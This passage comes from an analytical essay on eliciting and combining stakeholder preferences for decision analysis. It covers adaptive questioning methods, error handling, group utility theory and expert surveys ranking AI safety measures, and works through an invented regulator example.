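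The researchers also used ranges for the probability that crayfish were present, that trial fishing would detect them and that each response would eradicate them. They then applied interval dominance, which removes an option only if its best expected utility is below another option's worst. This ruled out using a biocide and raising the water's pH. When they fixed the probabilities of presence and detection at each combination of their extreme values, interval dominance also ruled out draining and dredging. Three options remained: only informing the public, draining the water to remove crayfish by hand, and removing them by fishing, which had the best worst case.

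Sahlin and colleagues conclude that their analysis supports the managers' decision to do nothing, but that fishing would have been better. Their figures justify the firmer conclusion that fishing is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of weights and every probability that crayfish were present. Edsman gave both options the same top score on all four attributes, and fishing had at least a 5% chance of eradicating the crayfish, while doing nothing had no chance. Interval dominance can't show this because it compares the best case for one option with the worst case for the other, even when the two cases require different weights. The firmer conclusion depends on a coarse cost scale, which gives the top score to any cost under 50,000 kronor.

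The study couldn't show what the affected groups wanted. They had disagreed about how to balance cost, environmental harm and the chance of success, but the ranges reflect only the uncertainty of one expert, who made value judgments as well as factual ones.

Even an incomplete ranking can be useful if the next step is to study a few options further. Sarabando and Dias look at rules for keeping such a shortlist small without leaving out the best option. A regulator who must pick one measure today can use maximum regret, which always gives a recommendation. If a few minutes of the interview remain, it is better to ask directly about the pair still in dispute.

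## Choosing the next question in a short interview

An analyst with five minutes left can ask only a few more questions, and most questions would not change the ranking. In adaptive elicitation, the analyst works out after each answer which question could most improve the recommendation, asks it, and stops when further answers could barely change the recommendation. If the list of options is long, the analyst needs a computer to choose each question, but the stakeholder sees only the questions.

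### Limiting the worst loss

Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, built the procedure around maximum regret, the most an option could lose to a rival under any weights that fit the answers:

1. Find the option with the smallest maximum regret.
2. If that regret is below a tolerance chosen in advance, recommend the option and stop.
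3. Otherwise, ask a question and discard all weights that contradict the answer.
4. Return to step 1.

In the invented example, the regulator has ranked the four improvements, and monitoring has the smallest maximum regret, 0.20. Suppose the analyst is considering two questions. Question A is "Is raising the cut in incidents from 5% to 30% worth at least as much as the best cost, no delay and the best checking together?" Question B is "Would you choose audits or monitoring?"

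| Question (invented figures) | Answer | Measure with the smallest maximum regret | Its maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Audits and monitoring tie | 0.20 |
| A | No | Monitoring | 0.11 |
| B | Audits | Audits | 0.083 |
| B | Monitoring | Monitoring | 0.083 |

A "yes" to question A eliminates incident reporting, because monitoring beats it under all the remaining weights. But the regulator might still put all the weight on incidents, in which case audits beat monitoring by 0.20, or split it evenly between incidents and cost, in which case staged release beats audits by 0.20. Either answer to question B more than halves the worst loss.

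Boutilier and colleagues suggest finding questions like B by asking the person to compare the recommended option with the rival that causes its maximum regret. Monitoring's maximum regret of 0.20 comes from audits, so the analyst asks the regulator to choose between those two. If the regulator chooses audits, staged release can't win under any remaining weights, and the remaining maximum regret of 0.083 comes from incident reporting. The analyst then asks, "Audits or incident reporting?" This regulator would find that easy, since audits have 130 points and reporting has 90. The answer reduces maximum regret to zero, and the regulator hasn't had to give any numerical weights.

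Viappiani and Boutilier found a more general reason to ask about such pairs. Under very general conditions, the best set of options to recommend is also the best set to ask a person to choose from. If the interview had to end after the ranking and the analyst could recommend two measures, audits and monitoring would be the best pair. The better of the two would be at most 0.083 worse than the best measure, the same figure as after question B.

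Boutilier and colleagues tested their approach on computer-generated users choosing rental cars described by 26 attributes. Each question asked whether one part of the user's utility function was above or below a certain level. The smallest maximum regret started at about 18% of the value of the best car, fell below 2% after 80 questions, and was almost zero after 160. In a house-buying problem, it fell from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions. The most successful rules for choosing questions concentrated on parts of the utility function that affected the leading options. Always asking about the widest remaining uncertainty worked less well because it wasted questions on combinations of attributes that no real product offered.

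Eighty questions are far too many for an hour with an official, but these problems had millions or billions of possible options. The simulated users never made mistakes, which is a more serious limitation. The researchers also didn't test questions that compare whole options, such as question B, though they expected these to work well.

### Using the likely answers

Maximum regret ignores how likely each answer is. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, started instead with a probability distribution over what a person might want. After each answer, their algorithm updates the distribution and finds the option with the highest expected utility. It stops if the expected loss from recommending that option is small enough. Otherwise, it picks the question with the highest expected value of information:

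EVOI = Σ P(answer) × (best expected total after that answer) − (best expected total now)

Suppose the analyst treats all weights that fit the regulator's ranking as equally likely. Monitoring then has the best expected total, 0.661. The regulator has a 36% chance of choosing audits in question B, and audits would then lead monitoring by 0.054 on average. The expected gain from asking B is therefore 0.36 × 0.054 = 0.019. Question A has a 50% chance of a "yes", which would put audits ahead by only 0.009 on average, and a "no" would leave monitoring ahead. The expected gain from asking A is 0.5 × 0.009, or about 0.004, so B is again the better question.

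Chajewska and colleagues also proved that when a question asks whether a value is above or below a threshold, the most informative threshold is always one at which two options have the same expected utility. Suppose the regulator's weights are settled and only the value of a 25% cut in incidents is uncertain. Monitoring overtakes audits when that value reaches 0.825, so the analyst should ask whether it is above or below 0.825. An answer about any other level might not settle which option ranks higher.

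They tested the algorithm on decisions about prenatal tests, using utility functions that other researchers had elicited from 51 pregnant women. They estimated the distribution from four fifths of the women and used the rest as test cases.

| Stopping rule | Average number of questions | Average utility lost | Largest utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 2.3–3.9 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.28 |
| Stricter | 5.9–9.0 | 0.001–0.015 | 0.087 |

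The ranges cover mothers of different ages, and utilities run from 0 to 1. These are very few questions for a problem with 108 possible outcomes. But the women never took the adaptive interview. The computer calculated their answers from the stored utility functions, so the test did not include misunderstood questions or fatigue.

The method also needs data from similar people. Hospitals collect utilities from many patients, but nobody has a comparable collection from AI regulators. An analyst could assume that all permitted weights are equally likely, as above, but a short interview provides only a few answers to correct any error in that assumption.

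### The most useful question may be the hardest

Question B's advantage is that it resembles a real decision and requires no numbers. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* puts the limit for meaningful comparisons at five or six attributes, and B involves four. But audits and monitoring differ on all four, so the regulator has to decide whether five more percentage points of incidents prevented and much better checking are worth $25m a year and five more weeks. The analyst began the interview because that judgement was hard. People who judge options as a whole also tend to focus on the few points they feel strongly about.

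The regulator may also have a position on audits already, or know which measure the industry prefers. In question B, anyone can see which answer leads to which recommendation, so a regulator who wants a particular result can give the answer that produces it. This is harder to do in question A.

Chajewska and colleagues note that people are most likely to make errors when a question is close to their point of indifference. On the regulator's swing weights, audits lead monitoring by the equivalent of only $2.5m a year, so question B is very close to that point. Question A is no better for this regulator, since both sides are worth 100 points, but it compares full improvements from a common starting point. In the prenatal study, the level in the question was on average 0.41 away from the woman's point of indifference for the first question, 0.21 for the second and 0.13 for the third, so the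 first questions were fairly easy and the next ones were harder.

The analyst could split B into two smaller questions: whether preventing five more percentage points of incidents is worth $25m a year, and whether the better checking is worth five more weeks of delay. At this regulator's prices, the first answer is no, by $5m, and the second is yes, by $7.5m. Splitting B makes each judgement simpler, but it doesn't remove the near-tie. The two answers favour different measures, so the analyst still has to find out which difference is larger.

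### Tests on people choosing cameras and laptops

Most experiments with real people come from market research. In conjoint analysis, researchers infer how much people value a product's features from their judgements of whole products or parts of them. In adaptive versions, software picks each question based on the person's earlier answers. The fast polyhedral method treats the possible weights as a region with flat sides and picks questions meant to shrink that region quickly.

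Netzer and Srinivasan (2011), in *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences*, compared this method with an established commercial one and with their own. In theirs, people first rank the improvements from the worst to the best level of each attribute. They then split 100 points between two improvements at a time, starting with the first, middle and last in the ranking. The software estimates the attributes in between by drawing straight lines, and looks for the gap where those estimates could be most wrong:

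largest possible error = (upper weight − lower weight) × (number of attributes in between) / 2

One participant's estimated weights were 21.4 for resolution, 8.5 for battery life and 0.7 for video. Four attributes lay between resolution and battery life, and five between battery life and video, so the possible errors in the two gaps were 25.8 and 19.5. The software therefore asked next about price, which was in the middle of the first gap.

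Participants in the first experiment, mostly students, ranked two sets of four cameras. Netzer and Srinivasan then checked how often each method predicted a person's first choice. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Method | People | First choices predicted | Average survey time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive self-explication | 52 | 61% | 15 minutes |
| Commercial adaptive conjoint analysis | 49 | 40% | 14 minutes |
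| Fast polyhedral method | 50 | 44% | 22 minutes |

Simple importance ratings, which the last two groups also gave, predicted 45%, so the 21 adaptive questions that followed them did not improve the predictions. In a second experiment, with laptops and 14 attributes, adaptive self-explication predicted 54% of first choices, while the commercial method and a fixed list of paired questions each predicted 46%.

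The ranking produced about half of the improvement in the camera experiment. The new method's accuracy was 52% with the ranking and one paired question, and 61% with five paired questions. It peaked at 64% after 13 questions and then slipped, perhaps because people were tired.

This is encouraging for short interviews, but Netzer and Srinivasan were testing their own method. When they reanalysed the laptop data with a technique that pools information across people, the lead over the commercial method shrank to 55% against 51%, which was not statistically significant. Slow software probably caused the polyhedral method's long survey time. The students also knew cameras well, and predicting someone's choice doesn't show that they thought it through.

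With four attributes, the new method would save nothing over swing weighting. The regulator would answer three paired questions, and the software would put delay halfway between cost and checking, at 35 points instead of 30. Audits would still rank first, but only by 0.642 to 0.640.

### Choices between two attributes at a time

Two other methods don't ask people to compare whole options or give numbers. Paul Hansen and Franz Ombler developed PAPRIKA ("potentially all pairwise rankings of all possible alternatives"). An analyst might ask the regulator, "Would you prefer a 25% cut in incidents at $60m a year or a 20% cut at $35m, if everything else were equal?" If the regulator prefers the first, the software also records that a 30% cut at $60m beats a 20% cut at $35m. It skips any question whose answer follows from earlier answers.

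For five attributes with three levels each, a person typically has to make about 25 choices, which takes about 12 minutes at half a minute per choice. Eight attributes with four levels each require about 95 choices, or about 48 minutes. The resulting scoring system covers every possible combination of levels, so the analyst can reuse it when new options appear. Regulators who expect new proposals every few months may find that worth the extra questions. If they only have to rank four measures, many of the choices will be irrelevant.

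FITradeoff, which Adiel de Almeida and colleagues published in 2016, is closer to a regret-based interview. It follows the traditional trade-off method, but the person only has to say which of two results is better, rather than find the exact point of indifference. After each answer, a linear programme finds which options could still come first, and the interview can stop when only one remains.

In the example, the analyst describes two imaginary measures, both with the worst levels of delay and checking. The first cuts incidents by 20% at $60m a year, and the second cuts them by 5% at $10m a year. The regulator prefers the first. With a straight-line value function, this means that cost has less than 60% of the weight of incidents. When the analyst reduces the first measure's cut in incidents to 15%, the regulator prefers the second, so cost has more than 40% of the weight of incidents.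 From four similar choices, the analyst finds that the weight of delay is between 20 and 40 points and that of checking is between 10 and 30.

These are the ranges that ruled out staged release and reporting in the earlier calculation and left audits with a maximum regret of 0.079. Six choices achieve about as much as one answer to question B. In each choice, the better result is worth the equivalent of $10m a year more than the other, four times the difference between audits and monitoring, so the regulator is more likely to answer correctly. All six take only a few minutes.

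### When an answer is wrong

A procedure that discards all weights contradicting an answer cannot recover from a mistaken answer. For a regulator who values all four improvements equally, incident reporting is the best measure, at 0.625, and the correct answer to question A is "no". If the regulator misunderstands and says "yes", the analyst discards every set of weights under which reporting wins. The best measure still available is then audits, at 0.583, however carefully the regulator answers later questions. Maximum regret may even fall to zero, because the analyst calculates it only over the remaining weights.

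Mistaken choices between nearly equal options lead to smaller losses. If the regulator in the main example chooses monitoring in question B, that answer rules out the true weights, but the loss is only 0.0125. Misunderstandings worry me more than near-ties because they can happen on any question.

 

Boutilier and colleagues chose questions so that no answer could contradict an earlier one. This saves time, but the analyst never sees a contradiction that would reveal a mistake. Netzer and Srinivasan deliberately asked two paired questions about each new attribute when one would have been enough. On average, 1.9 of a person's answers, or 11%, contradicted that person's own ranking.

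A probabilistic model of error keeps the contradicted weights but makes them less likely:

P(weights | answer) ∝ P(answer | weights) × P(weights)

If all permitted weights are equally likely, the probability that audits are better than monitoring is 36% before question B. Suppose people answer such questions wrongly 20% of the time. If the regulator chooses audits, the probability rises to (0.36 × 0.8) / (0.36 × 0.8 + 0.64 × 0.2) = 69%, not 100%. If the regulator chooses audits again when the analyst rewords the question, it rises to 90%. The 90% figure assumes that errors in the two answers are independent. If the regulator has misunderstood what monitoring involves, the second answer adds almost no information.

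It is more realistic to assume that errors are common near a tie and rare elsewhere. A standard formula is:

P(chooses audits) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (V(audits) − V(monitoring))))

With an invented k of 20, a regulator for whom audits lead by 0.0125 would choose them 56% of the time, rising to 98% if they led by 0.20. The analyst has to estimate k, ideally from repeated questions, and setting it too high brings back most of the original problem.

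A probability distribution over utilities does not by itself protect against wrong answers. Chajewska and colleagues used one but treated each answer as a firm limit, so a single wrong answer could still exclude the stakeholder's true utilities. If the analyst allows for errors, every set of weights stays possible, so maximum regret never falls and the analyst has to use expected loss instead. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* calculates each option's expected loss relative to every other option and recommends the option whose largest expected loss is smallest.

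### When to stop

*RIGA* (2023) combines regret-based questions with a search through many possible solutions. It uses the usual stopping rule, which is to keep asking until the smallest maximum regret falls below a tolerance. A tolerance of zero guarantees the best option if all the answers are right, but ruling out small losses can take many questions. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier (2002) argues that an analyst can safely ignore information that would improve the decision too little to justify the effort of obtaining it.

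Few stakeholders could say whether a tolerance of 0.083 is acceptable, so the analyst should convert it into money. After the regulator chooses audits in question B, reporting could still be better by the equivalent of about $15m a year under the worst-case weights. That easily justifies another half minute of interviewing. If the worst case were $500,000 a year, the analyst could stop, because the experts' cost estimates are unlikely to be that accurate.

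Adaptive questions don't always require software during the interview. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) covers choosing a whole set of questions in advance and choosing them one at a time, and tests the maximum-regret versions of both on synthetic data. For four measures, an analyst can draw a small tree on paper beforehand, with question B at the top and the follow-up to each answer below it.

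### Interviews by language models

A language model can ask questions in ordinary language and respond to answers that don't fit a form. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li and colleagues had models question people about which articles they wanted to read, how they judged moral cases and which email addresses a program should accept. The answers often conveyed preferences better than instructions or labelled examples that people wrote themselves, and people reported that the interview took less effort. The models are now several generations old, so these results are a poor guide to how well a current model would interview someone. The researchers also didn't ask people to weight attributes with stated ranges.

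That difference matters because small changes in a question can change a weight. In the earlier trade-off interview, starting at a 5% cut in incidents instead of 30% lowered the value of saving $50m from 50 points to 40. If a language model chooses its own starting number in each interview, two stakeholders may appear to disagree because they heard different numbers. A model might also summarise a vague answer as a clear trade-off, and a busy official might accept the summary. Fluent wording makes such leading questions harder to notice.

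The analyst can limit these risks by dividing the work. Ordinary software calculates regret and selects each question, using fixed ranges and starting numbers. The language model explains the question and clears up any confusion, and the analyst checks the transcript. To measure how much the starting numbers influence answers, the analyst can randomly assign people high or low ones and compare the resulting weights.

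A different proposal is to have a language model answer in a person's place. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed topics including the use of simulated experts to estimate AI risks. Some participants worried that the approach was new and lacked empirical validation. There was also a strong desire to test it, because few people know both AI and a field such as cybersecurity, and expert elicitation is expensive. Participants considered it promising that some simulated experts' estimates had correlated highly with those of human experts or with known results.

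Those are questions of fact, so later evidence can show that an estimate was wrong. A simulated regulator's weights can only be checked against the real regulator's answers, and anyone who has those no longer needs the simulation. Predicting the answers well also doesn't give a model the regulator's authority to decide what counts.

Before an interview, an analyst could still use simulated answers to find confusing questions, or as a rough starting distribution over the weights where no data from similar people exist. If that distribution is wrong but gives every set of weights some probability, the regulator's own answers can correct it. With only three or four answers, though, the result could still depend heavily on the simulation, so the analyst should repeat the calculation starting with all sets of weights equally likely and check whether the same measure ranks first.

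## Combining the answers of a few stakeholders

The regulator in the invented example is only one of the people whose preferences might count. Suppose the analyst also interviews a developer and a civil-society group, using the same ranges and straight-line value functions. The developer gives weights of 0.2 to the cut in incidents, 0.4 to cost, 0.3 to delay and 0.1 to outside checking. The civil-society group gives 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The best total in each column is in bold:

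| Measure (invented figures) | Regulator | Developer | Civil-society group | Average of all three | Average without the civil-society group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | **0.650** | 0.400 | **0.833** | **0.628** | 0.525 |
| Misuse monitoring | 0.638 | 0.585 | 0.445 | 0.556 | **0.611** |
| Incident reporting | 0.450 | **0.750** | 0.400 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Staged release | 0.550 | 0.490 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.520 |

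Audits have the highest average even though they come last for the developer. They lead monitoring by 0.072, nearly six times their lead for the regulator alone, but even this large lead depends on one interview. If the civil-society group had declined to take part, monitoring would have come first and audits third.

### Averages, rankings and discussion

The analyst could average the stakeholders' weights instead of their totals. The average weights are 0.367, 0.25, 0.183 and 0.2, which also give audits a total of 0.628. The two methods always give the same result if the model is additive and all the stakeholders have the same value functions.

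Averaging the stakeholders' totals can give a different result from averaging their weights and values separately if their value functions differ. Suppose the regulator values a 25% cut in incidents at 0.8, the developer at 0.9 and the civil-society group at 0.7. The average value is still 0.8, so average weights and average values still give monitoring 0.556. But the average of the three totals is 0.549, because the civil-society group puts twice as much weight on incidents as the developer and values this cut less. The analyst should then average the totals, since averaging weights and values separately mixes one person's weights with another's values.

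Combining rankings avoids using the totals. If each stakeholder's first choice gets 3 points, the second 2 and the third 1, audits get 6 points, monitoring 5, staged release 4 and reporting 3. Staged release now beats reporting, even though reporting had the higher average. Two of the three stakeholders prefer staged release, but only by 0.10 and 0.12, while the developer prefers reporting by 0.26. Scoring by rank ignores the size of these gaps, which is an advantage only if the analyst doesn't trust them.

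Stakeholders can also choose a measure through discussion, without a formula. They can agree on an option without agreeing on weights, as the interviewees did about restoring peatland at Rokua, and they can think of a better option than any on the original list. The public register from the earlier example, which was not among the original four measures, scores 0.625 for the regulator, 0.750 for the developer and 0.723 for the civil-society group. Its average of 0.699 is higher than the average for audits, and it would still rank first if the civil-society group were left out. Combining scores for the original four measures could not have produced this option. In a discussion, however, people may defer to whoever is most senior or most confident, so the analyst should record individual weights before the meeting.

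### Whether a group can have a utility function

Some critics think that any single score for a group is a mistake. Cooke (2005), in *Stakeholder Preference Elicitation*, imagines a population in which a third of the people rank Beethoven above Bach above Mozart, a third rank Mozart above Beethoven above Bach, and a third rank Bach above Mozart above Beethoven. Two thirds then prefer Beethoven to Bach, Bach to Mozart, and Mozart to Beethoven, so majority voting produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

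The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other ways of combining rankings also have defects. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking and meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Two of these conditions are that no single person always gets their way and that removing an option doesn't change the order of the rest. Cooke concludes that a group is not a rational individual, so analysts shouldn't model its preferences with a utility function.

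Cooke also doubts that the additive model fits individuals. His example is someone who would close a dirty factory when pollution is high and unemployment low, but keep it open when pollution is low and unemployment high. This is a weak counterexample, because an additive model gives the same answers if its value functions are curved so that extra pollution is worse when pollution is already high, and extra unemployment is worse when unemployment is already high.

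The argument from Arrow's theorem is stronger, but Keeney (1975), in *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility*, had already found a way around it. He kept Arrow's conditions but replaced the rankings with utilities, which also express how strongly people prefer one option to another. If results are certain, a rule for combining utilities meets the conditions as long as the group's score never falls when someone's utility rises, and rises with the utility of at least two people. Averaging is one of many rules that qualify.

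### Comparing one person's scale with another's

Keeney's solution requires someone to compare different people's strength of preference. Kirkwood (1972), in *Decision Analysis Incorporating Preferences of Groups*, illustrates the difficulty with a host who can make only one pot of a single drink for two guests. One guest ranks coffee first, then tea, then hot chocolate. The other ranks them in reverse, so tea seems a fair compromise. The host then asks both to rate the drinks from 1 to 10. The first guest gives coffee 6, tea 4 and chocolate 3, and the second gives chocolate 8, tea 7 and coffee 6. Coffee now seems best, with 12 points to 11 for each of the others. But a 6 might mean "very nice" to one guest and "just about drinkable" to the other. Kirkwood thinks careful questions can reduce this ambiguity but never remove it, so the host eventually has to make a judgement.

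In the three-stakeholder example, taking a plain average means assuming that going from a total of 0 (the worst level on everything) to 1 (the best) matters equally to all three. If it mattered 1.81 times as much to the developer as to each of the others, reporting would tie with audits for first place. The interviews can't measure such differences, because each person's weights sum to 1 however much that person cares about the decision.

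The best-known argument for adding people's utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It has three premises:

1. Each person ranks gambles by expected utility.
2. The group also ranks gambles by expected utility.
3. If every person finds two options equally good, so does the group.

By the third premise, the group's utility can depend only on the individuals' expected utilities. Tossing a coin to choose between two gambles gives each person the average of their expected utilities for the two, and by the second premise the same is true for the group. The group's utility must therefore be a weighted sum:

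U = Σ kᵢ × uᵢ

where uᵢ is person i's utility and kᵢ is how much it counts. (The theorem needs a further premise to rule out negative kᵢ, and Keeney supplies one.)

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't imply that the weights kᵢ are equal, so it doesn't justify a plain average. It also requires utilities, but a short interview without gambles produces only values. An analyst who averages the three totals chooses one of many rules that Keeney's conditions allow when results are certain.

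Fairness is a reason to question the third premise. Suppose two people each have a 50% chance of a utility of 1 and otherwise get 0. A coin toss could decide which of them gets the 1, or it could give both the same result. Each person finds the two arrangements equally good, so Harsanyi's group must be indifferent too. Keeney and Kirkwood point out that a group might reasonably prefer that both people get the same result.

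Keeney and Kirkwood (1975), in *Group Decision Making Using Cardinal Social Welfare Functions*, proved that other plausible conditions also restrict the group's function to special forms. Tamura (1986), in *Multiobjective Decision Making*, explains that they extended multiattribute utility theory to groups by assuming utility independence between people instead of attributes. In Kirkwood's earlier version, the group's function is either the weighted sum or the multiplicative form used above for the official who wanted both safety and checking. If k = 0.4 for each of two people, K is 1.25, and the shared result has an expected group utility of 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the unequal one.

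A group could care about fairness even when results are certain. To avoid leaving any stakeholder with a very low score, it could choose the measure with the highest minimum score. Here that is staged release, which has the lowest average of the four but never scores below 0.49. But this rule also assumes that 0.49 on one person's scale is comparable with 0.49 on another's.

To set the kᵢ, Keeney has someone judge whether it is better to raise the regulator's utility from 0 to 1 or the developer's. If the regulator's increase is better, they then judge how large an increase from 0 in the regulator's utility would be worth as much as the developer's full increase. This is a trade-off question between people instead of attributes. An outsider, whom Keeney calls a benevolent dictator, can answer it, or the group can agree on an answer. If the group can't agree, Keeney accepts that his method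 may not be usable.

Keeney acknowledges that when an outsider sets the kᵢ, the result is the outsider's own utility function. This narrows his disagreement with Cooke. The three stakeholders' answers don't by themselves contain a group utility function, but an official responsible for the decision can construct one from them. The analyst should therefore name whoever decided how much each stakeholder counts.

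### Paired comparisons

Cooke's alternative comes from consumer research. Experts score each option on the attributes. Stakeholders see the scores and say which option they prefer in every pair. The analyst places all the options on a scale based on the share of stakeholders who prefer one option to the other in each pair, then uses regression to estimate how an option's position on the scale depends on its attribute scores.

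In his invented example, ten people compare six cars. Six people prefer a Ford Focus to an Opel Astra, which puts the two fairly close together, at 0.45 and 0.27. Eight prefer the Focus to a Rolls-Royce, which ends up at −0.70. The analyst also counts circles in each person's answers, such as preferring a first car to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Four people have at least three circles, so the analyst can't reject the possibility that they answered at random. The analyst might interview them again.

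These consistency checks are useful, and people don't have to give numerical weights. But the regression needs many options. Cooke estimates five coefficients from only six cars, and the price coefficient is not significantly different from zero. Four safety measures would be too few to estimate five coefficients.

The distances on the scale also depend on how many people prefer an option, not how strongly they prefer it. If all ten people slightly preferred the Focus to the Astra, the method would count this as stronger evidence than a six-to-four split among people with strong preferences. For the three stakeholders in the safety example, the method gives the same order as giving points for places. Cooke says that the method can handle circular preferences because the three composers would all get the same score, but a tie doesn't show that people disagreed. Since the method turns individual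 rankings into a group order, it can't meet all of Arrow's conditions either.

Neslo and Cooke (2011), in *Modeling and Validating Stakeholder Preferences with Probabilistic Inversion*, take a better approach to disagreement by estimating how utility functions vary across a population. They call the search for one group utility function "a fool's errand." In their main application, people ranked 17 health states in overlapping groups of five. Neslo and Cooke used part of the data to fit a distribution of weights that would reproduce the share of people who gave each state each rank, then checked it against the rest. Each person's utility function in this study is a weighted sum, so Cooke accepts the additive model as long as the analyst tests it.

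With only three stakeholders, the analyst can show all three rankings side by side, as in the table at the start of this section, and does not need to estimate a distribution.

### Who took part and how well they answered

Suppose an analyst interviews eight people and reports their average weight on cost. The average may be wrong because these eight differ from the wider group the analyst wants to know about, or because their answers don't accurately reflect their preferences. Kirkwood's method allows for both kinds of uncertainty.

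If individual weights have a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the mean is:

0.15 / √8 = 0.053

For an average weight of 0.25, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.12 to 0.38. A shift of 0.01 was enough to reverse the regulator's ranking of audits and monitoring. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 225 interviews.

Measuring the same eight people more carefully would help only a little. If their true weights have a standard deviation of 0.12 and their response errors have a standard deviation of 0.09, the combined standard deviation is 0.15. Removing every response error would lower the standard error of the mean weight from 0.053 to 0.042, while interviewing sixteen people once each would lower it to 0.038. Neither change would remove a bias that everyone shares, such as a tendency to give nearly equal weights.

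The standard error means little unless the eight people are a random sample from a defined population. An analyst studying AI safety is more likely to approach people they already know and interview those who agree. The 0.053 then describes variation among people who are easy to reach. More interviews of the same kind would reduce the standard error without including anyone who was hard to reach. The same problem affects AI surveys with only a few raters. If the eight are the whole board that will make the decision, there is no sampling error.

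When the stakeholders are a few organisations chosen for their roles, leaving each one out in turn is more useful. Without the developer, audits still rank first, with 0.742 against 0.541 for monitoring. They also rank first without the regulator, with 0.617 against 0.575 for reporting. The top measure changes only when the civil-society group is left out, so the analyst should check that group's weights most carefully.

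### Exaggeration, power and absence

Stakeholders who know how the analyst will combine their answers may exaggerate. Suppose the developer claims to put half its weight on cost and half on delay. Reporting, the developer's true favourite, then has the highest average, at 0.617, and audits fall to 0.550. If the civil-society group responds by putting half its weight on incidents and half on outside checking, audits return to first place, by 0.606 to 0.567. The winner is the same as with honest answers, but a stakeholder who stays honest while the others exaggerate loses influence.

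Taking the median of the three totals instead of the average reduces this incentive. Audits have the highest median, 0.650, whether or not the developer exaggerates. But medians also ignore sincere strong preferences, and the result depends on whether the analyst takes the median of the totals or of the weights. With median weights, rescaled to sum to 1, monitoring scores 0.619 and audits score 0.611.

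Kirkwood warns that inaccurate answers, including deliberately misleading ones, are a particular problem when an analyst has many people to interview and little time for each. Even in a short interview, the analyst can at least ask the reason for any extreme weight and test it with a realistic trade-off. For example, a developer that claims to give incidents no weight should be willing to choose a measure that cuts incidents by 5% over one that cuts them by 30% to save a single dollar.

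The result also depends on who is interviewed. If the analyst adds a second developer with the same weights as the first, reporting ranks first, averaging 0.588 against 0.571 for audits. An industry with many companies can therefore outweigh people who share one organisation. The analyst can prevent this by averaging within each interest group and then across groups, although someone still has to decide what counts as a separate group.

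Some of the people most affected may have no organisation to represent them. People who will be harmed by a future incident can't yet be identified, and a civil-society group that claims to speak for them may have other priorities. To test whether their absence could matter, an analyst can add an imaginary stakeholder with plausible weights and see whether the ranking of the measures changes. These invented weights have no authority, so if the ranking does change, the analyst should look for real people to interview.

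### A formula for seven groups

Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, propose a formula for deciding how much each group counts in governing language models. They name seven groups: democratic institutions, civil-society organisations, regulators, technical experts, affected communities, industry and academic researchers. Each group proposes weights for different risks to democracy, such as surveillance and election manipulation. The formula gives group k this influence:

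uₖ = αₖ × log pₖ + βₖ × expertiseₖ + γₖ × impactₖ

influence of group k = e^(uₖ) / Σ e^(uⱼ)

Here pₖ measures how well a risk model fitted to past incidents agrees with the group's views. The factor αₖ is 1 for every group, βₖ is between 0.5 and 1.5, and γₖ is between 0.8 and 2.0, with the highest value for affected communities.

Sahoo and Chhawacharia argue that supposedly neutral risk assessments hide political choices, and that explicit weights let people challenge those choices. This is a good argument for publishing the weights. A regulator that meets companies every week but never meets the people their systems harm also gives groups unequal influence, without writing it down.

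One serious problem with the formula is that it gives the least influence to the groups that disagree most with the model. Because αₖ is 1, a group's influence is proportional to pₖ. If the model agrees with one group's views only a tenth as well as with another's, the first group gets a tenth as much influence, other things being equal.

The proposal also gives no scale for expertise or impact. If impact runs from 0 to 1 and two groups both score 1, the one with the highest impact factor can have 3.3 times the influence of the one with the lowest. If impact runs from 0 to 10 and both score 10, the ratio is about 163,000. The proposal gives no equation for how the groups' proposed weights enter the main severity score, which uses coefficients fitted to past incidents.

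If the groups' weights differ too much, the proposal requires them to discuss their reasons and see how other weights would change the score. If they still disagree, it adopts the most protective assessment from directly affected communities. This rule protects the people who would suffer the harm, but it gives them a reason not to compromise. It also makes the influence calculated by the formula irrelevant in the hardest disagreements. Sahoo and Chhawacharia acknowledge that their method may overlook unequal power and strategic manipulation, and that it is unclear how to choose legitimate community representatives.

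The method is still untested. The planned tests would apply it to past failures, including the Cambridge Analytica scandal over election manipulation. Testing only on failures can't measure how often the score would raise false alarms, and no historical case can settle how much influence a group deserves. A regulator could be just as open by publishing seven percentages with a reason for each, and far more people could challenge them.

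## Expert rankings of AI safety measures

An analyst ranking AI safety measures can start from existing lists. Several teams have asked experts to rate measures, research areas, grants or risks. Whether their rankings can replace stakeholder interviews depends on what the teams asked.

In *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts about practices for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at a wide range of tasks. They collected only numerical answers, so readers couldn't learn the reasons behind them. Later teams borrowed from their method or tried to fill its gaps.

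### Agreement that a measure works

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 experts to complete a survey for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, and 76 did. The experts judged 27 measures for companies that provide the largest AI models. For each measure, they said how strongly they agreed that it would effectively reduce each of four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. They could instead answer "I don't know" or "not feasible". They also chose the combination of ten measures that they thought would reduce these risks most.

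Four of the 27 measures resemble those in the invented example. The table gives the share of experts who agreed strongly or somewhat, and the share who included the measure in their ten.

| Measure | Critical sectors | Democracy | CBRN threats | Bias | Among the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits before release | 79% | 62% | 87% | 79% | 64% |
| Incident reporting | 91% | 72% | 91% | 70% | 55% |
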